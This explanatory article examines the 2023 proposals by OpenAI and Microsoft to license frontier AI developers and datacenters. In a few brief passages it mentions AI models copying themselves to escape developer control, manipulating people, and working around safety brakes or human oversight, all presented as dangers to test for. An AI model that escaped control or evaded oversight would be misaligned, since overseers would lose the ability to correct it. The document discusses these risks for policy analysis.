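# The 2023 proposals by OpenAI and Microsoft to license frontier AI developers

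## What Altman and OpenAI asked for, 16 to 22 May 2023

In May 2023 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Microsoft asked governments for new controls on the most capable general-purpose AI models, often called frontier models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May. OpenAI published a post on "superintelligence" on 22 May, and Microsoft published a policy paper on 25 May. All three mention licensing, but in different forms and for different models.

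A license is permission that a developer must get from a government body before acting and that the body can later withdraw. Registration only requires the developer to notify the government. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a registry for frontier models that would require disclosure but impose no standards or tests. Registration can still resemble licensing, since Hadfield would let the government suspend a registration, which would halt the model's deployment.

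OpenAI released GPT-4, its most advanced model at the time, in March 2023. An open letter that month called for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful. By the time of the hearing, about 27,000 people had signed it, according to the psychologist Gary Marcus, who was one of them. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019 and 2021 and announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023, although Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, stressed that Microsoft had no board seat and no control.

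### The written statement and the spoken one

Altman gave the subcommittee two versions of the proposal on 16 May 2023. The more careful one is his written statement for that day's hearing, which OpenAI's website dates 22 June. It starts from safety requirements under which companies would have their most powerful models tested internally and externally before release, and would publish the results. To make sure companies comply, Altman wrote, the US government should consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", together with incentives for full compliance.

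Altman also wanted the safety standards to change as the technology does. He suggested that the government convene a wide range of experts and organizations to write and regularly update both the standards and the rules on evaluation, disclosure and outside checking. He asked policymakers to think about how to apply licensing worldwide, possibly with some form of intergovernmental oversight.

Altman asked for "licensing or registration" without choosing between them. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, treats the two as separate tools. Registration would require OpenAI only to tell the government about its next model, while licensing would allow the government to refuse permission. Altman also did not say who would run either scheme, where the threshold would be or what the incentives would be, and he proposed no new agency.

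Altman's spoken opening was shorter than his written testimony. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he told the senators that the government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for development and release above a threshold of capabilities. The threshold is also in the written text, but the spoken version leaves out registration and incentives. The spoken request is weaker, with "might" in place of "should", but the tool is stronger, because licensing is the only form of control listed besides testing. The difference is weak evidence of strategy, since Altman had only a few minutes to speak and referred the senators to the written text for the rest. Neither version of the sentence mentions an agency.

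Press coverage combined the written and spoken versions almost at once. Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI 'Licenses'* mentioned only licenses in its headline but quoted the sentence from the written testimony, including "or registration". It then immediately described an agency that could grant and revoke licenses, a proposal from the question period.

### The answers to senators

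Marcus, who was also a witness, first suggested a new US regulator. Dick Durbin, the chair of the full Judiciary Committee, asked him which part of the government could handle the problems he had described, and Marcus replied that the country probably needed a Cabinet-level organization, and perhaps an international agency too. Altman then said that the United States should act first but that something global was necessary, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent. He thought this was more workable than it sounded because few companies could get enough competitive chips, and because the United States had power over both the chip supply chain and the companies.

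Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, got Altman to commit to a national agency. Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. When he asked whether "these tools you're creating" should need a license, Altman replied, "Yes. We've been calling for this." Altman said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic" about an agency more nimble than Congress. He also agreed that the agency should be able to take away a license and put a company out of business, saying, "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do."

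That exchange added to the proposal a regulator and a power to revoke licenses, neither of which Altman had mentioned in his prepared remarks. Altman's other answers show that he was not calling for ChatGPT to be licensed. The exchange sounds that way on its own because Graham's question did not mention a threshold, and Graham cut in before Altman could finish his next sentence.

The fullest version came in reply to John Kennedy of Louisiana, who asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make as "queen or king for a day". Altman gave three:

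- A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", could revoke the license, and would enforce safety standards.
- Those standards would center on tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before deployment. Altman's example was whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's control.
- Independent experts, belonging neither to the company nor to the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

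Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to send the names of qualified people. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* quotes the first of the three points as Altman's position and adds that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, echoed it shortly afterwards.

Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked Altman what "a certain scale of capabilities" meant, since any law would have to define what it regulates. Altman said the easiest approach would be a compute threshold, which would require a license for developers who use more than a set amount of computation to train a model. He said the threshold would have to change, and might need to come down as researchers find more efficient training methods, because the same amount of computation would then produce a more capable model. He preferred a threshold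 based on what a model can do, which he called harder to define but more accurate. When pressed for examples, Altman said he would rather follow up with something thoughtful, but he offered a model that can "persuade, manipulate, influence" what a person does or believes, and a model that could help create novel biological agents.

A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before it starts, but can find out what the model can do only by testing it once it exists. A capability threshold can therefore decide who needs a license to *release* a model, but for a license to *develop* one, somebody has to predict the model's capabilities, and compute is an obvious basis for the prediction. Altman wanted both stages covered but did not discuss this difficulty. When Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked about the six-month pause, Altman rejected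 a pause of fixed length. He said that what mattered was audits, adversarial testing and safety standards that "a model needs to pass before training", but did not explain how an untrained model could pass them.

Altman's persuasion example fits his stated aim for licensing much less well than his biological example does. Mazie Hirono of Hawaii said she could not imagine a licensing scheme able to cover so vast a technology, and pointed out that a rule on labeling AI-generated images would not need one. Altman agreed and said licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. He was unsure how far off that was. But the models of May 2023 could already persuade people to some degree. Altman had told Hawley that their ability to manipulate and persuade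 was one of his greatest concerns with an election a year away, and Marcus had cited a preprint reporting that opinionated language models change their users' views. Taken literally, a threshold at "can influence a person's beliefs" would have covered GPT-4. To be consistent with Altman's answer to Hirono, the law would have to specify how much persuasive ability requires a license, and he offered no measure.

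Others at the hearing proposed alternatives to OpenAI's approach to licensing. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, compared AI to a wrench, which can help to build a desk or an airplane under very different rules, and called it "a serious error" to regulate AI apart from its application. Under Graham's questioning she opposed a new agency but conceded that some tools might "potentially" need a license. In a later op-ed in The Hill, she argued that a new AI regulator would take years to set up and would know nothing about fields such as railroads. Marcus accepted both the agency and the license, but he favored a model based on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with requirements that depended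 on the scale of deployment. Before a product reached about 100 million people, its maker would have to present a safety case to outside scientists. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approach approval regulation, in which the government sets minimum experiments and makes the license depend on them. For small research deployments, Marcus (2023), in *Replies to Senate Queries*, asked only for "simple registration". Hawley argued that industry usually captures agencies and proposed instead a federal right to sue for anyone harmed by generative AI. Marcus thought the courts were too slow, since a case can take a decade. Montgomery agreed at the hearing that a duty of care fits such a right to sue, but three weeks later Montgomery (2023), in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, asked for enforcement by expert agencies "rather than through a private right of action".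 The disagreement between IBM and OpenAI has lasted, and Ball (2025) and a co-author, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, still considered the choice between regulating models and regulating uses central to frontier AI policy.

### The written answers of 22 June

Altman's written replies to senators' questions after the hearing are the closest thing to a considered restatement of his position. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) gave Kennedy and Durbin an identical passage saying that OpenAI supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements", where his written testimony had used "or" instead of "and". He pointed out that licenses are common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, and suggested that license holders could be required to assess risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art security and safeguards. The passage does not mention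 the proposed new agency.

The threshold also changed. The requirements would apply to future models likely to be more capable than those "previously shown to be safe". This threshold is relative, with no set amount of compute or list of capabilities, and it would rise each time a more capable model was shown to be safe. It places the burden on developers building models with untested levels of capability, which is its attraction. Its weakness is that a second developer could match the capabilities of a model already shown to be safe, with much worse safeguards, and arguably need no license. Altman listed the exact definition of the models covered among the "open questions", along with the burden on smaller firms.

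Most of this wording comes from OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), which the company had sent ten days earlier to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department. The comment explains more clearly how the requirements relate to each other. Developers would have to register and disclose training runs expected to produce a highly capable model, and they would need a license to create a model likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. The comment was also more favorable to using compute than Altman, who had called it merely the easiest option. It described the scale of computing resources as "a promising basis" for extra duties on companies like OpenAI, and suggested licensing the firms that supply the computing power as a further means of enforcement.

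Kennedy had also asked for a specific list of the tests a model must pass before deployment, following up Altman's second point at the hearing. No such list existed, and Altman instead enclosed the GPT-4 system card, which described the risks OpenAI had looked for and what it had done about them. He explained that the company was constantly refining its process. Sometimes it set a numerical target, such as the share of requests in a risk category that a model should refuse. At other times it relied on broader judgments, such as whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a stable point. An internal safety board more closely reviewed models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones, often because of greater computing resources. This may have been a sensible way to run a company in 2023, but a licensing agency could not have adopted it as a pass mark, so the tests at the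 center of the proposal still had to be developed.

### The superintelligence post of 22 May

Six days after the hearing, Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a short post, *Governance of superintelligence* (OpenAI, 2023). It defines superintelligence as future AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". The founders thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of the time. They offered three ideas, which they called initial thinking.

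The first is coordination among the leading projects, so that superintelligence arrives safely and society has time to absorb it. They suggested that major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join, or that developers could agree to cap how fast frontier capability grows each year, with a new organization backing the agreement. The post gives no figure for the cap and no method for measuring capability growth, and without a measure nobody could tell whether a company had broken the agreement. The cap is also slightly at odds with Altman's answer to Hawley. It differs from a pause because work would continue, but both would keep a developer from training the best model it could.

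The second and most detailed idea was an international authority. "We are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA", the founders wrote, referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. The AI authority would cover any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers comply with safety standards, limit how widely they deploy a system, and set how securely they must hold it. The founders had some hope that the plan was feasible, because tracking compute and energy use would help the authority find the projects it covered.

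OpenAI suggested that, before any treaty, companies could voluntarily adopt parts of what such an agency might one day require, and individual countries could then put those requirements into law. It said the agency should focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future, and let each country decide questions such as what an AI may say. OpenAI's third idea was that somebody has to work out how to make a superintelligence safe, which it called an open research question.

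The plan mentions licenses only once, in a list of burdens the founders would spare companies and open-source projects working below the threshold. That implies licenses for those above it, but the founders did not list licensing among the authority's powers. The real IAEA does not license reactors either; national regulators do.

The post also has a different target from the testimony. In the Senate, Altman discussed models that might be one or two generations away, a US regulator, and dangers including manipulation and biological weapons. The June wording could have applied to the direct successor of GPT-4. The post concerns systems beyond AGI, an international body and only existential risk. The founders judged the risks of AI at the time to be in line with those of other internet technologies. Altman's reply to Hirono, about systems on the way to AGI, falls between the two. A US licensing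 agency would fit into the post's second step, where individual countries write the rules into law, but the founders did not mention the agency Altman had endorsed the week before.

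## Microsoft's blueprint of 25 May 2023

Three days after OpenAI's post, Microsoft published *Governing AI* (2023), a 42-page paper that is the most detailed of the three proposals. The company's president, Brad Smith, presented it in a speech in Washington the same day. It has five recommendations for governments: build on existing safety frameworks, require "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure, write new law that follows the way AI systems are built, promote transparency and academic access, and form public-private partnerships. The rest of the paper describes Microsoft's internal rules. The licensing proposals are all in the recommendations on safety brakes and new law.

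Microsoft endorsed Altman's call to license the most capable models and supported creating a new regulator to run the scheme. It also proposed a separate license for the datacenters where those models run, which Altman had not mentioned. OpenAI suggested something similar less than three weeks later, in its comment to the Commerce Department agency.

### Three layers of rules

Microsoft wanted different rules for each of the three layers of an AI product. Users interact with an application, such as ChatGPT or Bing Chat. The application sends requests to a trained model, such as GPT-4, which runs in a datacenter with specialized chips.

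For applications, Microsoft mostly wanted governments to enforce existing laws. Laws against racial discrimination in mortgage lending, for example, apply even when a bank leaves the decision to a machine. Agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration would need to hire AI specialists, but most applications would need no new license. This position was close to those of IBM and Google, and Microsoft approvingly quoted a white paper in which Google asked existing regulators to update their rules for AI. Kahn (2023) noted in *Microsoft: Advanced A.I. models need government regulation*, published on the day of the launch, that Google had not called for a new agency. Microsoft thus accepted IBM's case for regulating uses at the application layer, while also accepting OpenAI's case for regulating the models themselves.

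Microsoft argued that highly capable models needed new law because their abilities are hard to predict. Larger models had shown abilities that the company had not foreseen and could not observe in smaller ones. Despite careful testing, it had sometimes learned what a model could do only after a controlled release to users. Microsoft praised the safety standards American developers had set for themselves, but thought society should not depend on self-restraint when other developers might be careless or malicious.

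### Which models would need a license

Microsoft wanted to license only a small number of very advanced models and leave alone the "rich ecosystem" of models that already existed. Like Altman, it considered compute a workable but imperfect measure and preferred a threshold based on capabilities. It suggested starting with a compute threshold, which it thought was unlikely to last, and moving to a capability threshold "in short order".

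This added a timetable of sorts to Altman's answer to Senator Ossoff. Microsoft also proposed a broader capability threshold, which would cover abilities that matter for safety and security as well as "new breakthroughs that we need to better understand before proceeding further". A model could therefore need a license because it was surprising, before anyone had identified a danger, which fits Microsoft's point about unpredictability.

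It is unclear whether GPT-4 would have needed a license. Microsoft used it to illustrate the new class of highly capable models, but it was also part of the existing ecosystem that the company wanted to spare from licensing. Microsoft did not give a compute figure that would have settled the question.

Experts objected that summer that compute is only one of many factors in a model's risk and that more of it does not always mean more danger, according to Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023). Microsoft had already conceded much of this, and a rough measure can still be useful for deciding which models to examine. Missing a dangerous model trained with less compute is a worse error than making the developer of a harmless one pay for an unnecessary assessment. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a developer of open models, told Axios that regulators must know exactly what they are measuring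 before they think about licensing. His objection is harder to answer, because Microsoft planned to move to a capability threshold that depended on tests researchers had yet to develop.

### How a model would get its license

A company planning a large training run would first notify the regulator. The company would assess the model's risks, looking especially for dangerous or unexpected capabilities, and have internal and external experts test it extensively before release. Microsoft also wanted "multiple checkpoints along the way" but did not say who would decide at each one whether the work could continue.

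Approval would depend on the risk found in testing and on how well users, regulators and others could manage any remaining risk. The company could then deploy the model for permitted uses in a licensed datacenter. A developer of open-weight models could hardly meet that condition. The license would thus cover particular uses of a model rather than give general permission to sell it. Monitoring would continue after release to check that the safeguards worked and that people kept control of the model. In his speech launching *Governing AI*, Smith added that license holders should tell the government about problems as they arise.

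Microsoft was less clear about when the developer would need permission. The text mentions a license "to develop or deploy" a model. In the accompanying chart, the developer meets safety requirements before release and then gets a license for deployment. Smith also described a license granted before deployment, once the agency knows about the testing. If permission came only at that stage, the developer's only duty to the government before training would be to give notice, which is registration. But a model can be dangerous before its release because someone can steal it. Microsoft called model weights "crown jewels" and warned that moving them across borders was trivially easy. A license to develop would address this danger, but the regulator would then have to judge a model that did not yet exist, a problem Altman had also left unsolved.

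Microsoft thought that national licensing would not be enough because model weights are easy to move. Five weeks after the blueprint, Smith (2023), in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, proposed putting model licenses and the duties of datacenter operators into a voluntary G7 code. Governments that joined would agree to build the code into their national systems. The code would also let developers use a safety approval from one country in another.

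### How a datacenter would get its license

Microsoft described datacenters as "an effective control point" because the most capable models needed so much specialized equipment. OpenAI developed GPT-4 on a supercomputer with more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 advanced graphics chips, which Microsoft had built for it west of Des Moines, Iowa. A regulator can find and inspect a building like that much more easily than it can find software.

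To get a license, an operator would have to meet technical requirements for cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", and possibly show that it complied with export controls. Microsoft did not set a standard for any of these. Once licensed, the operator would have continuing duties:

- It would protect the models from theft and attack, and exchange information about threats with the developer and the regulator.
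- In sensitive cases, it would check who was using a model.
- It might have to report any use of compute large enough to be a major training run, so that the regulator could investigate.
- It could help to enforce export controls as governments extended them to AI.
- It would have to be able to intervene when AI was running critical infrastructure.

Microsoft presents the reporting duty tentatively, as "one possible approach", but much of the enforcement would depend on it. Without such reports, the regulator would learn about a training run only if the developer chose to give notice, which a developer trying to avoid the license would not do.

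The text and the chart also differ on which datacenters need a license. The chart describes a license for "training and deployment" of powerful models, while the main text covers facilities used for "testing or deployment". Under the main text's wording, a developer could train a model in an unlicensed datacenter and then move it to a licensed one for testing, leaving the weights less protected in the meantime. Microsoft probably meant to include training, because just before that phrase it mentions the datacenters where developers build and deploy the models, and because a duty to report large training runs makes little sense for an operator that hosts none. A bill that copied the main text would still have this gap.

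Kahn pointed out another way around the datacenter license. A startup called Together had proposed linking unused computers, including people's laptops, into networks for training large models. This was a distant prospect for the most capable models of 2023, because each graphics-chip server in the Iowa machine had a 400-gigabit-per-second connection, far faster than a home internet line. This loophole would matter more if developers found ways to train such models over slower connections.

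### AI that runs critical infrastructure

The rule for critical infrastructure depends on what an AI system does, regardless of how much compute was used to train its model. Governments would first define a class of high-risk systems. Microsoft suggested starting with those that affect large networks, handle physical inputs or outputs, act with some autonomy and could cause large-scale harm. An AI system managing an electricity grid would probably qualify, but a power company's customer-service chatbot would not.

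Developers of the high-risk systems would have to build in safety brakes that could disengage the AI if it behaved in unintended ways, and operators would have to test the systems regularly. The AI could run only in a licensed datacenter, whose operator would have a second way to intervene if the safety brakes failed. CNN (2023) compared the arrangement to redundant circuit breakers. A modest model that controlled a city's water supply would have to run in a licensed datacenter, even if its developer needed no license.

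Smith compared the brakes to the one that Elisha Otis demonstrated in 1854, when he cut the cable of his own elevator in front of a crowd and did not fall. An elevator cannot work around its brake, but Microsoft itself asked whether a very capable AI could predict what its operators would do and work around them. It answered that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and found that neither was capable enough to evade human oversight. This finding applied only to those two models in 2023, as Microsoft accepted when it gave the possibility of more capable systems as a reason for licensing frontier models. A second switch controlled by a separate party is most useful against malfunctions and careless operators. Microsoft also wanted it to be "provable" that people could keep control at all times, but did not explain what would count as proof.

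### Know your cloud, customer and content

Banks must verify who their customers are, judge how risky they are and watch their transactions for signs of crime. Regulators call this rule "know your customer", or KYC. Microsoft extended it to AI under the name KY3C, which has three parts:

- **Cloud:** The developer of a powerful model would have to know which datacenters it was using to build and run the model, and use licensed ones.
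- **Customer:** In sensitive cases, the company that deals directly with the customer would have to know who was using the model. This could be the developer, the maker of an application or the cloud operator.
- **Content:** The public would be able to tell when AI had made a video or audio file, or altered certain kinds of original content, because the file would carry a label.

The customer rule is the closest to banking practice, but it is the hardest to assign to a particular company. A bank usually deals with its own account holders, but a person using an AI product may be a customer of an application company. That company buys access to a model from a developer, which rents computers from a cloud provider. In the blueprint's introduction, Microsoft gave the duty to whichever company has the direct relationship with the customer. In the section on datacenters, it gave the duty to the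 cloud operator "in certain instances" and said that governments still had to work out who should collect and keep the data. The operator might know only the application company, in which case it would need that company's records to identify the product's users.

The content rule is meant to inform the public and has little to do with licensing. Microsoft expected it to need separate laws.

### A cloud company proposing rules for clouds

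Microsoft sells cloud computing, and its plan would require developers of the most capable models to use licensed datacenters. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) describes cloud computing as a $600 billion market dominated by Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. Microsoft had also invested in OpenAI and given it cloud credits to train its models, as CyberScoop's *Microsoft urges lawmakers to adopt new guidelines for responsible AI* pointed out. Kahn reported fears of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to suit their business and keep out competitors.

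Microsoft wrote that licensed infrastructure did not have to belong to a "hyperscale cloud provider such as Microsoft". A power company, for example, could build its own and apply for a license, and developers of advanced models could run their own facilities or choose among several licensed vendors. Smith told the Washington audience that Microsoft fit in "at every layer", but that it would be a huge mistake to think the plan was only for big companies.

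This answers the claim that the licenses would be reserved for large clouds. Any operator that met the standards could apply, and Microsoft would need licenses too. The reply is also fairly convincing for a power company with a small, specialized system, which could run on modest equipment. It is much weaker for developers of frontier models, few of whom could afford to build a suitable datacenter. Microsoft itself wrote that its 2019 investment in OpenAI came from OpenAI's need for expensive computing resources. If the developer of GPT-4 had to rely on Microsoft, the right to build a private datacenter would be of little use to a smaller rival.

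Cloud customers have several vendors to choose from, but the choice is limited. Microsoft (2024) listed Amazon, Google, Oracle and IBM among the established cloud companies, as well as four large Chinese firms and some smaller specialists. Moving between them can be hard. According to ProMarket, the British competition regulator found after a two-year investigation that technical barriers, software licensing and fees for moving data out tie customers to their existing cloud provider. A datacenter license would narrow the choice further if some of the smaller operators failed to get one.

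The duties of datacenter operators could create a further conflict of interest. A cloud company might have to report its customers' large training runs and help the regulator check that those customers were licensed. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also develop AI, so some of those customers would be their competitors. A regulator could address this by restricting how operators use the information and banning them from treating rivals worse, but the blueprint includes neither safeguard.

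Critics also pointed to the cost of compliance. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?* noted that Microsoft had nearly 350 people working on AI governance and that few companies could match its resources. The number somewhat overstates the advantage, since only a little over a third of them did this work full-time, in roles that included engineering and sales. Compliance staff may be a small expense for a company that can already pay for a frontier training run. A long wait for approval could do more harm, especially if Microsoft's datacenters already had licenses when a competitor applied.

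Microsoft had compared its datacenter license to the regulation of telecommunications networks. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, wrote for Brookings that licenses to use the airwaves had come to protect the companies that held them, as the industry wore down the public duties attached to the licenses. The comparison is imperfect, because two radio stations cannot share a frequency without interference, while licensing one datacenter would not stop another from getting a license. But Wheeler's point about duties does not depend on scarcity, because licensed cloud companies would also have the motive and the money to lobby for weaker conditions.

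### What Microsoft did not specify

Microsoft called these "early ideas" that needed more work, and a policy paper does not need the detail of a bill. Still, several of the missing provisions would decide how strict the scheme was and whom it favored:

- **Threshold:** Microsoft gave no amount of compute above which a model would need a license, and no list of capabilities to replace it later.
- **Penalties:** It promised to support "effective enforcement" but named no fines or other punishments. The paper does not mention revoking a license either, although Altman's proposal included that power.
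- **Duration:** A license might last for a fixed period or for as long as the model was in use. Microsoft also did not say whether a developer would need a new one after changing the model.
- **Deadlines:** Smith wanted licensing to "move forward quickly" so that it did not slow innovation, but neither he nor the paper set a time limit for decisions.
- **Appeals:** There is no procedure for a developer or datacenter operator to challenge a refusal.

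The lack of deadlines and appeals is relevant to the objection about large clouds. A startup with a single model might run out of money while it waited for a decision or disputed one, whereas Microsoft could keep earning money from its other products.

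## What the proposals meant for smaller developers and open source

Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft all wanted to spare small developers from licensing, but none of them wanted to spare open source as such. In 2023 "open source" usually meant an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. Openness doesn't depend on a developer's size, since a startup can keep its weights secret and a company as large as Amazon can release them. Under all three proposals, a small developer working below the threshold would have needed no license, but an open-weight model above it would have had no exemption.

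### What each company promised

Altman brought up smaller developers and open source several times at the hearing. When Ossoff asked him what a law should cover, he said it should not stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source projects and researchers working at a smaller scale. He added, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, that there "still may need to be some rules there". He said less capable models could go ahead under "a different framework", which he did not describe.

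When Peter Welch of Vermont later asked what could go wrong with a new agency, Altman named two dangers. The agency might slow American industry so much that China moved ahead, or it might impose a burden that OpenAI could handle and a smaller company could not. He wanted the pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, but said smaller developers would still have to "comply with things" because a smaller model can also cause great harm. Under his proposal, small developers would therefore not need a license but would still have to follow lighter rules. Near the end of the hearing, he told Cory Booker of New Jersey that new startups were creating their own models, and that any new rules or agency should "preserve that fire".

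OpenAI's founders wrote in their post on superintelligence that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licenses or audits. They argued that applying similar standards to much weaker technology would "water down the focus" on the most dangerous systems, a reason Altman had not given the senators. The threshold was much higher than the one in his testimony, since the post was about systems beyond AGI. Taken literally, the exemption covered every model that existed in May 2023, including OpenAI's GPT-4.

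Microsoft said it did not want to regulate the range of existing models, and it called smaller open-source models "clearly" important. It supported the National AI Research Resource, a proposed US program to give academics computing power and data, and wanted to open it to universities in allied countries. It promised researchers more access to its own models and OpenAI's through an API, which lets them send requests to a model on Microsoft's servers without getting the weights. It also promised nonprofits free or cheap AI tools.

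A university with enough computing power can train a model and publish it. With only API access, it can test how a finished model behaves, which is enough to check many of a company's claims, but it cannot examine the model's internal workings or change its weights. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard counts these abilities among the main advantages that companies with full access have over everyone else. Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, was one of the strongest critics of licensing in the summer of 2023.

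### Open-weight models above the threshold

Under Altman's plan, the developer of a very capable open-weight model could in principle have received a license if the model passed the safety tests and an independent audit. The tests would have been harder to pass than for a closed model, because people who download the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Revoking a license would also have been much less effective, because the agency could have stopped the developer from distributing the model but could not have recalled copies already downloaded.

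Microsoft's plan was more restrictive. In practice, it would have ruled out the free release of a covered model's weights, because a developer could deploy a licensed model only for permitted uses in licensed datacenters. Anyone who downloads a model can run it on their own machines for any purpose, where the developer cannot monitor it and no datacenter operator can check who is using it. The developer could share the weights with several licensed operators, but that would not be an open release.

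Microsoft neither proposed a ban on open-weight models above the threshold nor discussed such models, but its remarks on secrecy suggest that its proposal would have ruled them out. It used weights as its example of an area where "many experts believe that secrecy will be essential for security", and it wanted datacenter operators to protect highly capable models from attackers. Microsoft's blueprint does not mention an exception for models that tests had shown to be low-risk, but a regulator might have made one, because Microsoft wanted the controls on deployment to depend on risk.

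Howard was criticizing *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 white paper that also discussed licensing, but his objection applies to Microsoft's plan too. He argued that nobody can ensure a general-purpose model will never be used for harm, just as nobody can ensure this for a computer or a pen. A regulator who insisted on that assurance would have to keep the model behind a restricted service such as ChatGPT. The few people with full access would then have far more power than everyone else, and others would have a strong motive to steal the weights. Howard preferred to regulate high-risk uses and to let many people have the full models, so that experts in cybersecurity and biological weapons could use them for defense.

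The case for open defense is strongest for software, where someone who finds a flaw can often fix it and distribute the fix within days. It is weaker for a new pathogen, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute. For that case, Howard proposed securing the equipment an attacker would need, such as DNA printers. He admitted this would be a big job, but thought it smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers.

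Altman believed an API could spread a model's benefits without the weights being released. He told Booker that OpenAI's API put the technology "in the hands of a lot of people" while letting the company keep safeguards in place, and that many new businesses were building on it. API access helps startups that need a model for their product, but not those that want to compete with OpenAI. Startups that rely on the API also depend on OpenAI's prices and terms.

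### Which models a threshold would catch

A rough calculation shows how far most open-weight models of 2023 were from the frontier. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta released LLaMA in February 2023. Training the largest version, which had 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens took an estimated 5.5 × 10²³ operations. None of the 2023 proposals set a compute threshold, but later US rules used one of 10²⁶ operations, about 180 times LLaMA's total.

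The same calculation gives a similar answer for Kimi K2, a much more capable open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2025. K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, and only those count in the calculation. Training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ compute threshold. Yet K2 did better than the original GPT-4 on standard tests of mathematics and programming, so a capability threshold set just above GPT-4 would have covered it.

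*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If K3 uses the same share of its parameters for each token as K2, it would have to train on about 186 trillion tokens, 12 times as many as K2, to reach 10²⁶ operations. This estimate excludes training after the main run, which can add a good deal of compute. K3 was nevertheless close to the frontier. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that it scored 57 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of nine evaluations, against 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

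In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap was somewhat larger in cybersecurity, where a regulator might well want a capability threshold. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. If a regulator set its threshold at a fixed level of hacking ability, an open-weight model would probably cross it about half a year after the first closed model.

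Under the relative threshold in OpenAI's June 2023 wording, an open-weight model three months behind the leading closed models would arguably have needed no license if regulators had accepted those closed models as safe. But the evidence of safety would have come from models whose developers controlled access and could add safeguards later, and developers can do neither once people have downloaded the weights.

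Altman had suggested that a regulator could lower the compute threshold as training became more efficient, but this would gradually extend licensing to smaller developers. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan thought falling costs would defeat licensing altogether. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they pointed out that training an image-recognition model to a given level of performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open-source language models, would cost less than $1 million to train. That estimate uses nearly the lowest price they found for renting a chip, and the highest would put the cost at about $2.3 million. A great many organizations could afford either amount.

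They concluded that licensing would provide "a few years of time" at most, after which too many developers could afford a model above any fixed capability threshold for a government to police them. Those years could still be valuable if researchers used them to find better safeguards. The argument is weaker against a threshold that rises with the frontier, because the most capable models remain expensive. But a rising threshold would exempt older models from licensing even if they were still dangerous.

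A US license could have stopped Amazon from releasing Ergo, but Moonshot could still have released an open-weight model from China. American users would then have downloaded the Chinese model, unless other countries joined the scheme or the United States also restricted the use of foreign weights.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Hawley objected to a new agency, saying that agencies "usually get controlled by the people who they're supposed to be watching". Marcus warned Welch more broadly that regulation could be like "greenwashing", where the government appears to act but only keeps out "the little players" with a burden that big companies can carry. Marcus still supported both a license and an agency.

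Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who chaired the subcommittee, also worried that rules could help "the big guys" get bigger and exclude competitors. He thought a new agency would fail without enough money and scientific expertise, and told the witnesses that otherwise "you guys will run circles around them". An agency without that expertise could serve the industry even if no one was corrupt, because it would have to accept what the companies told it.

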